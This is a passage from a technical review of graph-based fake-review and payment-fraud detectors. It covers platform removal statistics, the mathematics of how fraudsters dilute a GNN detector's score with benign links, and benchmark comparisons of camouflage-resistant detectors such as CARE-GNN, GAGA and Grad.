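The team also tried the method without labels on Amazon's Home & Kitchen category, which has about 65,000 products. Two of the 20 clusters contained 3.4% of the products but about 70% of those likely to have bought reviews. However, the team had identified the likely buyers with its own classifier, whose strongest features were among those used to form the clusters. The result therefore shows that the pattern is concentrated in a small part of the catalogue, but it is weaker evidence that sellers bought reviews for those products.

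He and colleagues argue that links are harder to manipulate than text, because a seller can ask for different wording but cannot easily find reviewers who work for nobody else. The argument is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their data come from 2019 and 2020, when sellers may have had little reason to avoid sharing reviewers. They also point out that if Amazon banned every product such a detector flagged, a seller could get a competitor's product banned by buying fake reviews for it.

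Using only public data, the method in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) recovered 92.2% of the recruited reviewers whom the team had identified independently. Of the 100 bursts of reviews it ranked most suspicious, 87 belonged to products the team had seen in the Facebook groups. In Amazon reviews from 2023, it placed about one in eight verified five-star reviews inside structures that look like coordinated recruitment.

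That last figure needs more caution than the other two. A method can find 92% of known recruits and still flag many innocent people, and the check on the top 100 covers only the strongest cases. A review can also be part of such a structure without anyone having paid for it. Still, the estimate is hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim that more than 99% of the products its customers view have only authentic reviews. Amazon counts products rather than reviews, so the gap would be smaller if the coordinated reviews were concentrated on a few products.

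Both studies are relevant to relation camouflage. A paid reviewer with an ordinary shopping history has many honest neighbours, but shared customers still link the paid reviews. Similarly, in the Amazon dataset, fraudsters who reviewed the same product were linked to each other more often than expected by chance.

### What platforms and regulators report

Amazon says it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024, up from 250 million the year before. For 2025, it gives only a figure of "hundreds of millions", and says its legal action shut down more than 100 websites that tried to facilitate fake reviews and scams.

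Yelp publishes more detail. Users contributed about 22 million reviews in 2025. Yelp's software recommended about 70% of them and did not recommend 17%. Staff removed another 11%, including reviews lost when Yelp closed an account, and users withdrew the remaining 2%. The software scores quality as well as honesty, and during the year Yelp tuned it to hold back more reviews that lacked detail. A review that Yelp does not recommend may therefore be short but sincere, which makes the filter's decisions less reliable as labels for fraud.

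Yelp also closed nearly 2,000 accounts over review-exchange rings and other suspicious review activity. It sent other platforms more than 1,020 reports of offers to trade or sell reviews, and the platforms acted on 60% of those reports.

Reddit's figures for the first quarter of 2026 include 23 million blocked views of spam, according to Clubic's *Et pourquoi pas ?*, in addition to the posts and votes it removes each day. Human moderators accounted for more than 52% of content removals in the second half of 2025. Engadget reports Reddit's claim that users saw 20% less spam than in the previous quarter. How much spam users see is a more relevant measure than the number of removals, but Reddit can presumably count only views of spam that it eventually recognised.

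The US Federal Trade Commission proposed a rule on fake reviews in 2023, and the final version took effect in October 2024. It bans businesses from buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and allows civil penalties for knowing violations. Because the rule prohibits the transaction itself, investigators can prove a violation from messages and payments without using a detector. The rule doesn't require platforms to disclose how many fake reviews they miss.

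### What a removal count leaves out

Suppose a platform blocks $B$ reviews, a share $p$ of them really are fake, and its detector catches a share $r$ of all the fakes that people submit. These are the detector's precision and recall. The number of fakes that get through is

$$M = B\,p\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

The platform publishes only $B$, the number of reviews it blocked, which is not enough to work out how many fake reviews it missed. Suppose all 275 million reviews that Amazon blocked in 2024 were fake. If the detector caught 95% of fakes, about 14 million got through, but if it caught half, 275 million did.

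Trends in the number of blocked reviews are also hard to interpret. The number can rise because the detector improved, because fraudsters made more attempts, or because a lower threshold also blocks more genuine reviews. An excellent detector might even reduce the number by deterring fraudsters.

Yelp closed 1.3 million accounts in 2025, 138% more than in 2024 (which implies about 550,000 closures in 2024). About 890,000 of the accounts closed in 2025 belonged to a single wave of fake airline support lines. Without that wave, closures would have fallen to roughly 410,000.

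Van der Sar reports in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop* that Reddit banned 79% fewer forums for repeated copyright infringement in the first half of 2026, while removing 19% more items over copyright. Reddit gave no reason for the changes.

Estimating $r$ requires a list of fakes compiled without the detector. The Facebook groups supply one, and a platform could create another by having investigators check a random sample of its published reviews. Lists drawn from such groups have their own bias, because sellers who recruit in a group that a research assistant can join are probably easier to catch than sellers who recruit through private contacts.

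### Text written by language models

The clearest number comes from Yelp, whose systems filtered out nearly 500,000 reviews in 2025 that showed signs of AI writing, about 2.3% of the year's contributions. Yelp forbids reviewers to use outside AI tools, so the total probably includes reviews by real customers who used a chatbot to polish their writing. It leaves out generated reviews that read like human ones, which are the ones a fraudster would want. Yelp gives no error rate for this filter.

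Planting posts on Reddit for chatbots to repeat has become an industry. Clubic reports that Profound, which specialises in getting brands into chatbot answers, has been valued at more than one billion dollars. Reddit now uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour, starting before a new account's first post. None of this shows how much of the planted material language models wrote, since companies can also pay people to write it.

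The data in the Facebook-group studies end in early 2021, before cheap chatbots were available. At that time, sellers paid people to write reviews partly because people wrote convincingly. A detector using only the text reached an AUROC of 0.857 on those reviews. Nobody has published the same test on reviews bought since, and text is unlikely to work as well on them.

### How closely WeChat Pay's fraudsters resemble honest users

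The 83.2% similarity reported in *Grad*, against 41.8% for the Amazon dataset, comes from WeChat Pay, the Chinese company Tencent's payment service. Tencent supplied the data and employs some of the researchers. The larger of two samples covers 441,640 users, 0.33% of them labelled as fraudsters. Each user has 50 features, which the team says platforms typically build from transaction records such as whom a user paid and how much. The team describes fraudsters who build up an ordinary payment history and then commit a little fraud at random times.

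The percentages measure how closely fraudsters' features resemble those of benign users. *Grad* gives no formula for them, but one of its charts compares users with their neighbours in the graph, so the figures may be averages over linked users only.

Fraudsters can have features very similar to those of honest users and still be easy to detect, so the remaining 16.8% is not a measure of how faint the signal is, as the team treats it. Cosine similarity, a common measure, compares the direction of two lists of numbers. If every honest user has the features (5, 5, 1) and every fraudster (5, 5, 3), the similarity is 0.97, yet the third feature separates the two groups perfectly. The disguise on WeChat Pay was far from complete, since a support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores links, reached an AUROC of 0.90 from the features alone on the smaller sample of 4,371 users.

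The comparison is also weak evidence about public data in general, because an appendix to the paper puts the public Yelp dataset above 80% as well. Amazon is the outlier, and other results in the paper support this. A simple neural network that used only the features had an AUROC of 0.97 on Amazon, 0.82 on Yelp and 0.84 on the smaller WeChat Pay sample. Detectors' high scores on Amazon are therefore a poor guide to how they would do against payment fraud, even if its features do not leak the label. Yelp looks closer to WeChat Pay, at least by this measure.

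By the paper's own measure, 26.5% of a fraudster's neighbours on WeChat Pay are also fraudsters, against 8.7% on Yelp, although fraud is about 44 times rarer in the WeChat Pay sample. The measure is unclear, and its Yelp value is less than half the corrected 18.4% for the merged graph. If the comparison holds even roughly, WeChat Pay's fraudsters hid their behaviour much better than their connections, as Amazon's paid reviewers did.

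The team calls the pattern "Adaptive Camouflage". But the data are a snapshot, so they don't show how the same fraudsters behaved before and after a detector began to catch them. An account that behaves honestly most of the time will resemble honest accounts whether or not its owner is trying to evade detectors.

### Graph detectors in service

Amazon says its deep graph neural networks help it remove groups of bad actors and point investigators to suspicious activity, but it has published no accuracy figures for them. Alipay's team reported how many accounts its GNN caught each day, a figure with the same weakness as any removal count. Yelp says its software uses hundreds of signals but doesn't name the type of model, and Reddit credits language models.

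WeChat Pay researchers compared a new detector with two graph-based models already running on the platform. The existing models had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.80 and an AUPRC of 0.79 each, while the new detector had an AUROC of 0.93 and an AUPRC of 0.88. These scores are very unlikely to reflect ordinary traffic. When one user in 300 is a fraudster, a detector can have an AUPRC as high as its AUROC only if it ranks the fraudsters it misses below almost every honest user. The test group probably contained a much larger share of fraud. The paper doesn't report the group's size or the length of the test, so it is unclear whether performance fell as fraudsters responded.

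Reports of how fraudsters respond are rarer still. Facebook's team saw no adaptation while it evaluated its detector, which used neighbours' features but was not a GNN. Amazon's *Creating a trustworthy reviews experience* reports that as Amazon got better at detecting connections between buying and selling accounts, bad actors moved to social media, where Amazon cannot easily see the deal or the relationship behind it. This is the closest the public record comes to showing fraudsters change their links because a detector used them, but Amazon gives no numbers and doesn't say whether its detectors got worse. Recruiting elsewhere hides the contact between seller and reviewer, but the reviews still appear on Amazon, where two products with the same paid reviewers remain linked.

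Even WeChat Pay may not know how well its system detects fraud, because of how it updates that system. Blacklists and fixed rules first block some users, and the graph model scores the rest. Experts then examine the users ranked as high-risk, and the company adds their verdicts to the data it uses to update the model and the rules. Fraudsters whom the model scores as safe never reach the experts, so these mistakes enter the data only if a victim complains or somebody checks at random.

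## Why changed links and features move a detector's score

In an evasion attack, the fraudster cannot change the detector's weights and can affect the score only by changing a node's features or the neighbours that the aggregation step combines. How far a change moves the score depends mainly on the type of aggregation and on what the detector learned in training about fraudsters' neighbours.

### Diluting an average

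Suppose a detector's score rises with the share of fraudsters among an account's neighbours. Each fraudulent neighbour carries the value 1 and each benign one 0, so the mean is that share. If $f$ of an account's $n$ neighbours are fraudulent and it gains $k$ benign links, the share becomes $f/(n+k)$. It drops below a threshold $t$ once

$$k > \frac{f}{t} - n$$

An account with 8 fraudulent neighbours out of 10 needs seven added benign links to fall below a threshold of one half (8 of 17 is 47%). An account with 80 out of 100 needs 61. Both start at 80%, but the one with more neighbours is harder to disguise. Removing links to fraudsters instead takes the same number of changes at this threshold, seven for the first account and 61 for the second.

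One new neighbour with value $x$ moves a mean $m$ over $n$ neighbours by $(x-m)/(n+1)$. Some well-known results on GNNs look alarming because they come from graphs with few links per node. In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) tried every possible single-link change on Cora, a graph of scientific papers linked by citations. For 80% of the papers, adding one link could change the predicted class, and for 14%, deleting one could. A paper in Cora has about four links on average, compared with about 167 for a review in the merged Yelp graph and about 740 for a user in the merged Amazon graph. With that many links, one more moves the mean of a feature by at most 0.6% of the feature's range in Yelp and 0.14% in Amazon. Yelp's same-user relation is more like Cora, with about two links per review.

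Chen and colleagues attacked the graph convolutional network (GCN), which uses a weighted mean. A neighbour with d links gets a weight proportional to 1/√(d + 1), so an account with one link has ten times the weight of an account with 199. This makes sparsely connected accounts useful to an attacker.

Chen and colleagues suggest replacing the mean with the median. They compare the two by breakdown point, the smallest share of bad inputs that can push the output arbitrarily far. One bad input is enough for the mean, while half of the inputs must be bad for the median. The median therefore protects against one neighbour with extreme features, but camouflage relies on many ordinary neighbours. In the example with 8 of 10, the median is 1 at first, 0.5 after six benign links and 0 after seven, so it first falls below 0.5 at the same link as the mean.

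### Sums and maxima

The same links have a different effect on the other two common aggregations:

| Neighbours | Mean | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 fraudulent of 10 | 0.80 | 8 | 1 |
| with 7 benign links added | 0.47 | 8 | 1 |
| 80 fraudulent of 100 | 0.80 | 80 | 1 |
| with 7 benign links added | 0.75 | 80 | 1 |
| with 61 benign links added | 0.497 | 80 | 1 |

If a feature is 1 for fraudulent neighbours and 0 for benign ones, its sum counts the fraudulent neighbours, and adding benign ones doesn't lower it. The fraudster would have to cut links to accomplices, each of which lowers the sum by one. But real neighbours have other features, which are also summed. If one of these is 1 for every neighbour, its sum is the number of neighbours, and the network can learn to subtract half of that number from the fraud count. For an account with 8 fraudulent neighbours out of 10, the result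 is 3. Each added benign link lowers it by 0.5, so seven links make it negative, the same number needed to bring the average below one half. A detector that sums can therefore be as easy to dilute as one that averages, depending on its weights.

A maximum keeps only the largest value of each feature. Adding benign links can't lower it, and the fraudster would have to cut all eight bad links to bring it to 0. But a single new link can raise it. If the network has learned that a high value of some feature, such as account age, indicates honesty, the fraudster can get that value by linking to one very old account. Maxima also stop being informative in large neighbourhoods. If 5% of honest users give only five-star ratings, a group of 200 honest users almost certainly includes one of them, and everyone linked to the whole group gets the same maximum for that feature.

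### From platform actions to graph edits

So far the attacker has added links one at a time, but one review of a product with 200 other reviewers can add 200 "same product" links (fewer if some of those reviewers were already neighbours). If an account has 8 fraudsters among its 10 neighbours and all 200 new ones are honest, the fraud share falls from 80% to 8 of 210, or 4%. If 7% of the new neighbours are fraudsters, it falls to 22 of 210, or about 10%. The review moves the fraud share among the account's neighbours towards the fraud rate among the product's reviewers.

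However, a fraudster may be unable to add a single chosen link. Reviewing a product to link to a particular reputable user also links the fraudster to everyone else who reviewed it. A shared-device link to that user would require access to their device.

If a detector averages each relation separately, easily added links dilute only the average for their own relation. Account A in the worked example at the start had three ordinary neighbours through shared products and two suspicious ones through a shared device, and scored 0.87. Adding 200 ordinary product neighbours would leave the score at 0.87, because the product average was already ordinary and the device average wouldn't change. If the detector merged the relations into one average, the same 200 links would move that average from (0.44, 0.76) to (0.21, 0.60), almost exactly an ordinary neighbour's values.

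The effect of an action also depends on what a node represents. The table applies the rules Dou and colleagues used to build their two graphs. Platforms' internal rules are not public.

| Action | Amazon graph (nodes are users) | Yelp graph (nodes are reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Review something that 200 others have reviewed | Up to 200 product links, plus links to users who gave the same rating within a week | A new node; the account's earlier fake review gains one link, to the new review |
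| Change a fake review's star rating | Some rating links disappear and others appear | The review leaves one group of reviews of that business and joins another |
| Reword a fake review | Text links may change, including those between other users | Features may change, but links don't |
| Delete a fake review | Links that depended on it disappear | The node disappears |

Rewording can affect other users because the Amazon text rule keeps the most similar 5% of all pairs, so when one pair enters, another drops out. The first row of the table matters most. On the Amazon graph, an ordinary review can add enough neighbours to outweigh an account's bad ones, while on the Yelp graph it gives the fake review only one new neighbour. The other reviews of the second business are two steps away, so a one-layer detector, which Dou and colleagues used in their main comparison, doesn't use them.

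Most attack research does not model how a single review can add many links at once. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) limits only the number of links an attacker inserts or deletes, and notes that many other studies do the same. The attack by Choi and colleagues chooses how many links each new node has, but on a review site that number depends on how popular the reviewed products are. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska's *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) uses a more flexible definition, with a set of "fragile" links that an attacker may change, a total budget and a budget for each node. Each fragile link can still change independently of the others. A budget of five links per node therefore rules out a review that links its writer to 200 other reviewers. Raising the budget to 200 allows that review, but also lets the attacker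 hand-pick 200 honest neighbours, which no single review could produce.

*Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023) matches platform behaviour more closely, using a graph that links users to the posts they shared. The attacker controls only certain accounts and can add shares but not delete them, because the platform may keep a record of deleted shares. In the direct attack, an account with a history of sharing real news shares the fake story. In the indirect attack, an account that has already shared the fake story goes on to share real ones, which are then two steps from the fake story in the graph.

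Wang and colleagues also give accounts different prices. Cheap bots have one earlier share each, while expensive crowd workers have more than 20, all of real news. If a bot's earlier share was real news, sharing the fake story leaves it with an even split of real and fake news among its neighbours. An account with 20 real stories has a split of 20 to 1, so the mean of its neighbours stays much closer to real news.

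### Features the fraudster can and cannot change

A fraudster can change an account's own features by behaving differently. Suppose account A spreads out its activity and gives fewer five-star ratings, lowering its features from (0.3, 0.6) to (0.1, 0.3). With the weights from the earlier example, its score falls only from 0.87 to 0.77. If the features of its two accomplices on the shared device instead fall from (0.9, 1.0) and (0.7, 1.0) to (0.4, 0.6) each, A's score drops to 0.38, even though A's own behavior hasn't changed. The device relation has twice the weight of A's own features in this example, so a gang gains more by disguising all its members than by disguising only the one under suspicion.

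There are many other features a fraudster cannot set directly. On Amazon, other shoppers cast the helpful votes on a review. The platform computes activity counts from its own logs and turns text into numbers by a method the fraudster may not know. Attack research often leaves this difficulty out of its *price* and *budget* measures, because the attack writes the desired numbers straight into the graph. *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* (2024) criticizes node-injection attacks for producing feature values that cannot be turned back into real attributes, so an attacker would know which features a fake account should have but not what it should post.

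Theory can identify the worst possible feature change. For a two-layer GCN, *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives it as

$$\Delta \mathbf{X}^{*} = \delta\,\mathbf{v}_1\mathbf{w}_1^{\top}$$

where $\delta$ is the budget. The vector $\mathbf{w}_1$, which comes from the learned weights, is the direction in which every node's features move, and $\mathbf{v}_1$, which comes from the graph, sets how far each node moves. A fraudster could carry out only the part of this change that concerns accounts under their control. The formula therefore gives a ceiling on the damage, and the real threat may be far below it.

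An account's actions also change features and links together. An ordinary review written as cover adds product links and changes the account's average rating and the spread of its activity over time. Experiments that change only links or only features leave out part of the change in the detector's input.

### When honest neighbours raise the score

All of this assumes that the detector treats honest neighbours as a sign of honesty, which it may not have learned to do. If fraudsters in the training data have a larger average share of fraudulent neighbours than honest users do, training rewards a detector for raising the score as that share grows, and adding honest neighbours should lower it. If fraudsters instead average 5% fraudulent neighbours and honest users 15%, a detector can learn the opposite, and adding honest neighbours then raises an account's score. The Yelp user graph described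 earlier, where fraudsters were linked to one another less often than their numbers would suggest, may be such a case.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, studied when averaging helps at all. They analysed random graphs with two classes, in which two nodes link with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they don't. In these graphs $a = p/(p+q)$ and $b = q/(p+q)$. Averaging makes a node easier to classify if its number of links exceeds

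$$\frac{(p+q)^2}{(p-q)^2} = \frac{1}{(a-b)^2}$$

The formula gives the same result in both directions, so two links are enough whether same-class links are nine times as likely as cross-class links or one-ninth as likely. If $p$ and $q$ are equal, no number of links helps.

On Yelp, about 18% of a rejected review's neighbours in the merged graph are also rejected reviews. If rejected and recommended reviews have equally many links, about 14% of a recommended review's neighbours are rejected. By the same reasoning, a review would then need roughly 480 links before averaging helped, but the average review has 167. In the same-user relation, two links would be enough, but most rejected reviews have none.

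Ma and colleagues also added links between classes to Cora. Accuracy first fell and then recovered, reaching 86% when only a quarter of links joined nodes of the same class, which was higher than on the original graph. It recovered only when each class had its own pattern of new neighbours, and random links only lowered it. They trained a new model on each altered graph, and a platform can also retrain its detector. Camouflage that works against today's detector could become a recognisable pattern after retraining, if many fraudsters use it and the platform has labelled enough of them.

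Some detectors can more easily learn to limit the influence of benign neighbours. *Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* (Zhuo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that an ordinary GNN applies the same weights $\mathbf{W}$ to all neighbours, so $m$ benign and $n$ fraudulent neighbours have a total influence of $(m+n)\mathbf{W}$. When benign neighbours far outnumber fraudulent ones, they dominate both the score and the training. Separate weights change the total to $m\mathbf{W}_1 + n\mathbf{W}_2$, and training can then shrink or even reverse the influence of benign neighbours. This requires knowing which neighbours are benign. For unlabelled neighbours, the paper's model mixes the two sets of weights in proportions that it computes from the description of the account it is judging, and the fraudster controls part of that description.

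### Heterophily and robustness

*How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) formalises these intuitions as theorems. The theorems assume that the attacker changes one link after training, the detector is a linear GNN averaging each node with its neighbours twice, and every node has the same share $h$ of neighbours with its own label.

The first theorem covers graphs where $h$ is at least one divided by the number of classes, or one half for the two classes in fraud detection. In these graphs, a link change hurts the detector only if it makes the graph more heterophilous, by adding a link between nodes of different classes or removing one between nodes of the same class. Changes to the target's own links also do more damage than changes to links one step away.

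The second theorem covers graphs with a lower $h$, where the number of links matters. Let the target have $d$ links and the node at the other end of the changed link have $d_a$. With two classes, the direction reverses if $d_a \geq (d+2)/d$ and

$$h < \frac{d_a d - d - 2}{2 d_a (d+1)}$$

The limit is 0.40 if both nodes have ten links and 0.49 if both have 100. Below the limit, a fraudster becomes easier to catch by linking to an honest user and harder to catch by linking to another fraudster.

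Fraud graphs fail several of the assumptions:

| Assumption | Fraud graphs |
|---|---|
| Both classes have the same share $h$ of like neighbours | Honest users mostly have like neighbours, while fraudsters mostly don't |
| Nodes near the training nodes have equally many links | A review of a popular product creates hundreds, a review of an obscure one only a few |
| Features reveal every node's label equally clearly | Feature camouflage is an attempt to prevent this |
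| Only one link changes | One review can change hundreds |

The first failure is the most serious. When two classes share a single $h$, $a$ equals $h$ and $b$ equals $1-h$. Then $a$ exceeds $b$ exactly when $h$ is above one half, so the theorem can predict the attacker's best move from $h$ alone. In a graph with 7% fraud and random links, $a$ and $b$ are both 7%, so the links carry no information about fraud, even though 87% of them join nodes with the same label and the graph looks strongly homophilous. Anyone applying the theorems to a fraud graph therefore needs $a$ and $b$ separately.

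The proof also assumes that a new link doesn't dilute the weight of existing ones, so it includes only the new neighbour's own contribution. It weights that contribution by the new neighbour's number of links, although the average it defines would use the target's number. This affects the size of the effect but not its direction.

Zhu and colleagues tested the predictions using Nettack, a standard attack, with one link change per target. On three citation graphs, every successful change made the graph more heterophilous, and nearly all were additions. On a two-class Facebook network with $h$ of 0.53, only half of the successful changes linked nodes with different true labels, but all linked nodes that the GCN had placed in different classes. This suggests that the useful neighbours for a fraudster are those the detector classifies as honest, including other fraudsters it has missed.

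Nearly all the nodes that Nettack linked to on the heterophilous graphs had one or two links. Such nodes are hard to find among a popular product's reviewers, who are all linked to one another.

Zhu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity*, found that attacks increased homophily on Squirrel, a heterophilous graph. The second theorem allows this reversal. On Chameleon, another heterophilous graph, the attacks added links between nodes whose neighbours had different features but whose own features differed no more than usual. A detector that removes suspicious links by comparing only the two accounts' own features could therefore miss these links.

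According to the third theorem of Zhu, Jin and colleagues, a harmful link change does less damage if a layer gives a node's own description more weight than a plain average would, as long as $h$ is above one half. In their tests on the Facebook network, the attacker could change as many links as each target had, before training. Accuracy on the targets fell from 56% to 0% for the GCN, but only from 60% to 34% for GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own description separate from its neighbours' descriptions. A model that ignored links stayed at 58%. The formula Dou and colleagues give for fraud detectors also keeps them separate. In fraud detection this protection has a drawback, because the fraudster has more control over an account's own features than over almost anything else the detector uses.

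## Detectors designed to resist camouflage, and their benchmark scores

When a detector averages over all of an account's neighbours, honest neighbours lower a fraudster's score. Since 2020, researchers have built detectors that instead drop some neighbours, average honest and fraudulent ones separately, or use the contrast between an account and its neighbours as evidence. They have presented these detectors as resistant to camouflage. Reported AUROCs on the Yelp graph rose from 0.76 in 2020 to 0.99 in 2025, but the detectors were tested on old records, in which no fraudster was responding to them.

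### How CARE-GNN filters neighbours

Dou and colleagues published CARE-GNN (camouflage-resistant GNN) together with the Amazon and Yelp graphs. For each node, it scores how similar every neighbour is, keeps the most similar ones under each relation, and then combines the relations.

CARE-GNN compares predicted labels, because raw features barely separate spam neighbours from honest ones on Yelp. A one-layer network, trained directly on the known labels, turns each node's description into a single number. The distance between nodes $v$ and $u$ is the gap between their numbers, and their similarity is one minus that distance:

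$$D(v,u) = \big|\tanh(\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{h}_v)) - \tanh(\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{h}_u))\big|, \qquad S(v,u) = 1 - D(v,u)$$

MLP is the one-layer network, and tanh limits its output to between −1 and 1. Two accounts with the same output have a similarity of 1, even if their features differ. The network uses only a node's own features, so CARE-GNN needs one prediction per node instead of one per link. This greatly reduces the number of predictions on the Amazon graph, where users average more than 700 links.

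For each relation $r$, the filter then ranks a node's neighbours by their similarity to the node and keeps the top share $p_r$. Suppose the network scores a fraudster 0.8 and its five neighbours 0.7, 0.6, −0.2, −0.5 and −0.6, where higher scores are more suspicious. If $p_r$ is 0.4, the filter keeps the neighbours at 0.7 and 0.6, so the three honest-looking ones no longer dilute the average.

Now suppose the fraudster's features look honest, and the network scores the fraudster at −0.5. The closest neighbours are then those at −0.5 and −0.6, so the filter drops both suspicious accounts. CARE-GNN can therefore undo relation camouflage when the fraudster's features are suspicious, but when the features are well camouflaged, the same filter removes the remaining evidence, which is the link to suspicious neighbours.

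The share $p_r$ is also the same for every node, which limits how much dilution the filter can undo. In the earlier example of an account with 8 fraudsters among 210 neighbours, a $p_r$ of 0.5 keeps 105 neighbours, of whom at most 8 are fraudsters. For fraudsters to be in the majority, $p_r$ would have to be below about 8%, and every other account would then lose more than nine-tenths of its neighbours too.

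CARE-GNN sets $p_r$ by reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards. Each $p_r$ starts at 0.5 and moves by 0.02 after each epoch, which is one pass through the training data:

$$p_r \leftarrow p_r + 0.02\,f, \qquad f = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } G^{(e)} \le G^{(e-1)} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $G^{(e)}$ is the average distance between fraudsters in the training data and the neighbours that the filter kept in epoch $e$. The adjustment ends once the last ten rewards sum to between −2 and 2. Dou and colleagues use only fraudsters for this step because missing a fraudster harms a platform more than a false alarm does.

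This rule is a weaker search than the name suggests. If the similarity scores stayed fixed, the threshold $p_r$ would only alternate between two values near its starting point. Raising it would let in less similar neighbours and increase the average distance, so the rule would lower it again, and lowering it would have the opposite effect. The threshold can move further only because the label network keeps learning, which changes the distances. Still, Dou and colleagues found that the thresholds settled at different values for different relations, and that the detector trained faster and more smoothly than when it kept half or all of the neighbours.

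In the last step, CARE-GNN averages the kept neighbours within each relation to get $\mathbf{h}_{v,r}$, and then combines the relations:

$$\mathbf{h}_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\mathrm{AGG}\big(\mathbf{h}_v^{(l-1)} \oplus \{p_r \cdot \mathbf{h}_{v,r}^{(l)}\}_{r=1}^{R}\big)\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The threshold $p_r$ doubles as the relation's weight, so a relation counts for more when the filter keeps more of its neighbours. This choice of weight made little difference in tests. Dou and colleagues also tried a plain mean and two kinds of learned weights, and with 40% of nodes used for training, the four versions had AUROCs between 0.744 and 0.757 on Yelp and between 0.895 and 0.897 on Amazon.

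At that training share, CARE-GNN reached 0.757 on Yelp against 0.525 for a plain GCN, and 0.897 on Amazon against 0.743. GraphConsis, an earlier detector that filters neighbours by raw feature similarity with a fixed threshold, scored 0.621 on Yelp and 0.855 on Amazon. With only 5% of nodes for training, CARE-GNN still reached 0.713 and 0.895. All these figures are the best test results over thirty epochs. A platform couldn't choose when to stop training that way, so they overstate how well every model would perform in use.

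The similarity network matched the full detector on Amazon without using any links, so the neighbour filter contributed little to the gain there.

### Balancing, grouping and contrast

PC-GNN (2021) focuses on the shortage of fraud examples. According to *SCFCRC* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), it corrects for the class imbalance with a sampler that chooses which nodes to train on and a label-aware selector that chooses which of their neighbours to aggregate. Like CARE-GNN, PC-GNN excludes most of the neighbours that are dissimilar to a node. The two detectors differ in emphasis, because CARE-GNN also trains on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest nodes.

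GAGA, from 2023, keeps unlike neighbours but stops them from mixing. For each relation, and for each number of steps from the node, it replaces the single average with one average per group:

$$\big[\,\mathbf{h}^{-},\ \mathbf{h}^{+},\ \mathbf{h}^{*}\,\big]$$

These are the averages over neighbours labelled honest, neighbours labelled as fraudsters, and neighbours whose label the detector doesn't have. A transformer, a network that learns how much weight to give each item in a sequence, then processes all the averages together. If an account has eight neighbours labelled as fraudsters, adding seven labelled honest leaves the fraud average $\mathbf{h}^{+}$ unchanged.

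The protection covers only labelled neighbours. When 40% of the nodes are available for training, roughly 60% of an account's neighbours fall into the unlabelled group, where honest accounts dilute fraudulent ones as before. New accounts, which are the easiest for a fraudster to create, have no labels.

BWGNN, from 2022, uses the contrast between an account and its neighbours. It is a spectral detector, which treats a feature as a signal spread over the graph. The signal has a low frequency where linked nodes have similar values and a high frequency where their values differ sharply. Averaging keeps the low frequencies and removes the high ones. Suppose a feature is 0.9 for a fraudster whose neighbours average 0.2, and 0.6 for an honest user whose neighbours average 0.5. Averaging each account with its neighbours gives 0.55 in both cases, but subtracting the neighbours' average gives 0.7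 for the fraudster and 0.1 for the honest user.

BWGNN combines several filters, each sensitive to a different band of frequencies, because the signal shifts from low towards high frequencies as fraud becomes more pronounced. Honest neighbours can therefore help to expose a fraudster whose features differ from theirs, but good feature camouflage shrinks that difference towards zero. *Grad* also argues that honest nodes are so numerous that training gradually turns such filters back into averaging ones. In that paper's tests, however, BWGNN was the strongest competing detector on both public review datasets, with an AUROC of 0.973 on Amazon and 0.902 on Yelp.

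Zhang and colleagues ran the other detectors on the same split, with 40% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. The table gives their averages over ten runs.

| Detector | Yelp AUROC | Yelp AUPRC | Amazon AUROC | Amazon AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.741 | 0.326 | 0.917 | 0.827 |
| CARE-GNN | 0.785 | 0.397 | 0.882 | 0.761 |
| PC-GNN | 0.815 | 0.480 | 0.949 | 0.844 |
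| GAGA | 0.944 | 0.801 | 0.963 | 0.882 |
| SCFCRC | 0.954 | 0.835 | 0.963 | 0.890 |

GraphSAGE, a general-purpose GNN with no defence against camouflage, beat CARE-GNN on Amazon by both measures. The largest gain on Yelp is from PC-GNN to GAGA, probably in part because GAGA uses more information. PC-GNN uses labels to train and to select neighbours, while GAGA also uses the neighbours' known labels as input when it makes a prediction. If a third of a restaurant's other reviews from the same month are labelled spam, that is strong evidence about the next review, whatever its features.

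### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

SCFCRC addresses both feature and relation camouflage. It first spreads the known labels along the links, ignoring all features, to give every node a provisional label. A network trained on these provisional labels then produces cleaned-up features. SCFCRC groups neighbours as GAGA does, for both the original and the cleaned-up features, and adds extra groups for neighbours that have only provisional labels. Four smaller models, called experts, process these groups. Three focus on one relation each and the fourth covers all three, on the assumption that fraudsters disguise their links under some relations but not all. Another network sets the weight given to each expert.

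Removing the feature-cleaning part lowered the AUROC on Yelp from 0.954 to 0.949, and removing the experts had almost the same effect. GAGA without either part scored 0.944. The parts that Zhang and colleagues added against camouflage raised the AUROC by about 0.01 on Yelp and did not raise it on Amazon.

Grad, the detector from the WeChat Pay study, targets fraudsters whose recorded behaviour closely matches that of honest users. It shuffles all nodes into random groups of 32, which breaks up the neighbourhoods that fraudsters have arranged. A diffusion model then generates new links within the groups. A separate network, trained to place nodes with the same label close together, steers the diffusion model away from linking fraudsters to honest users. The final detector applies BWGNN's filters to both the original and the generated links.

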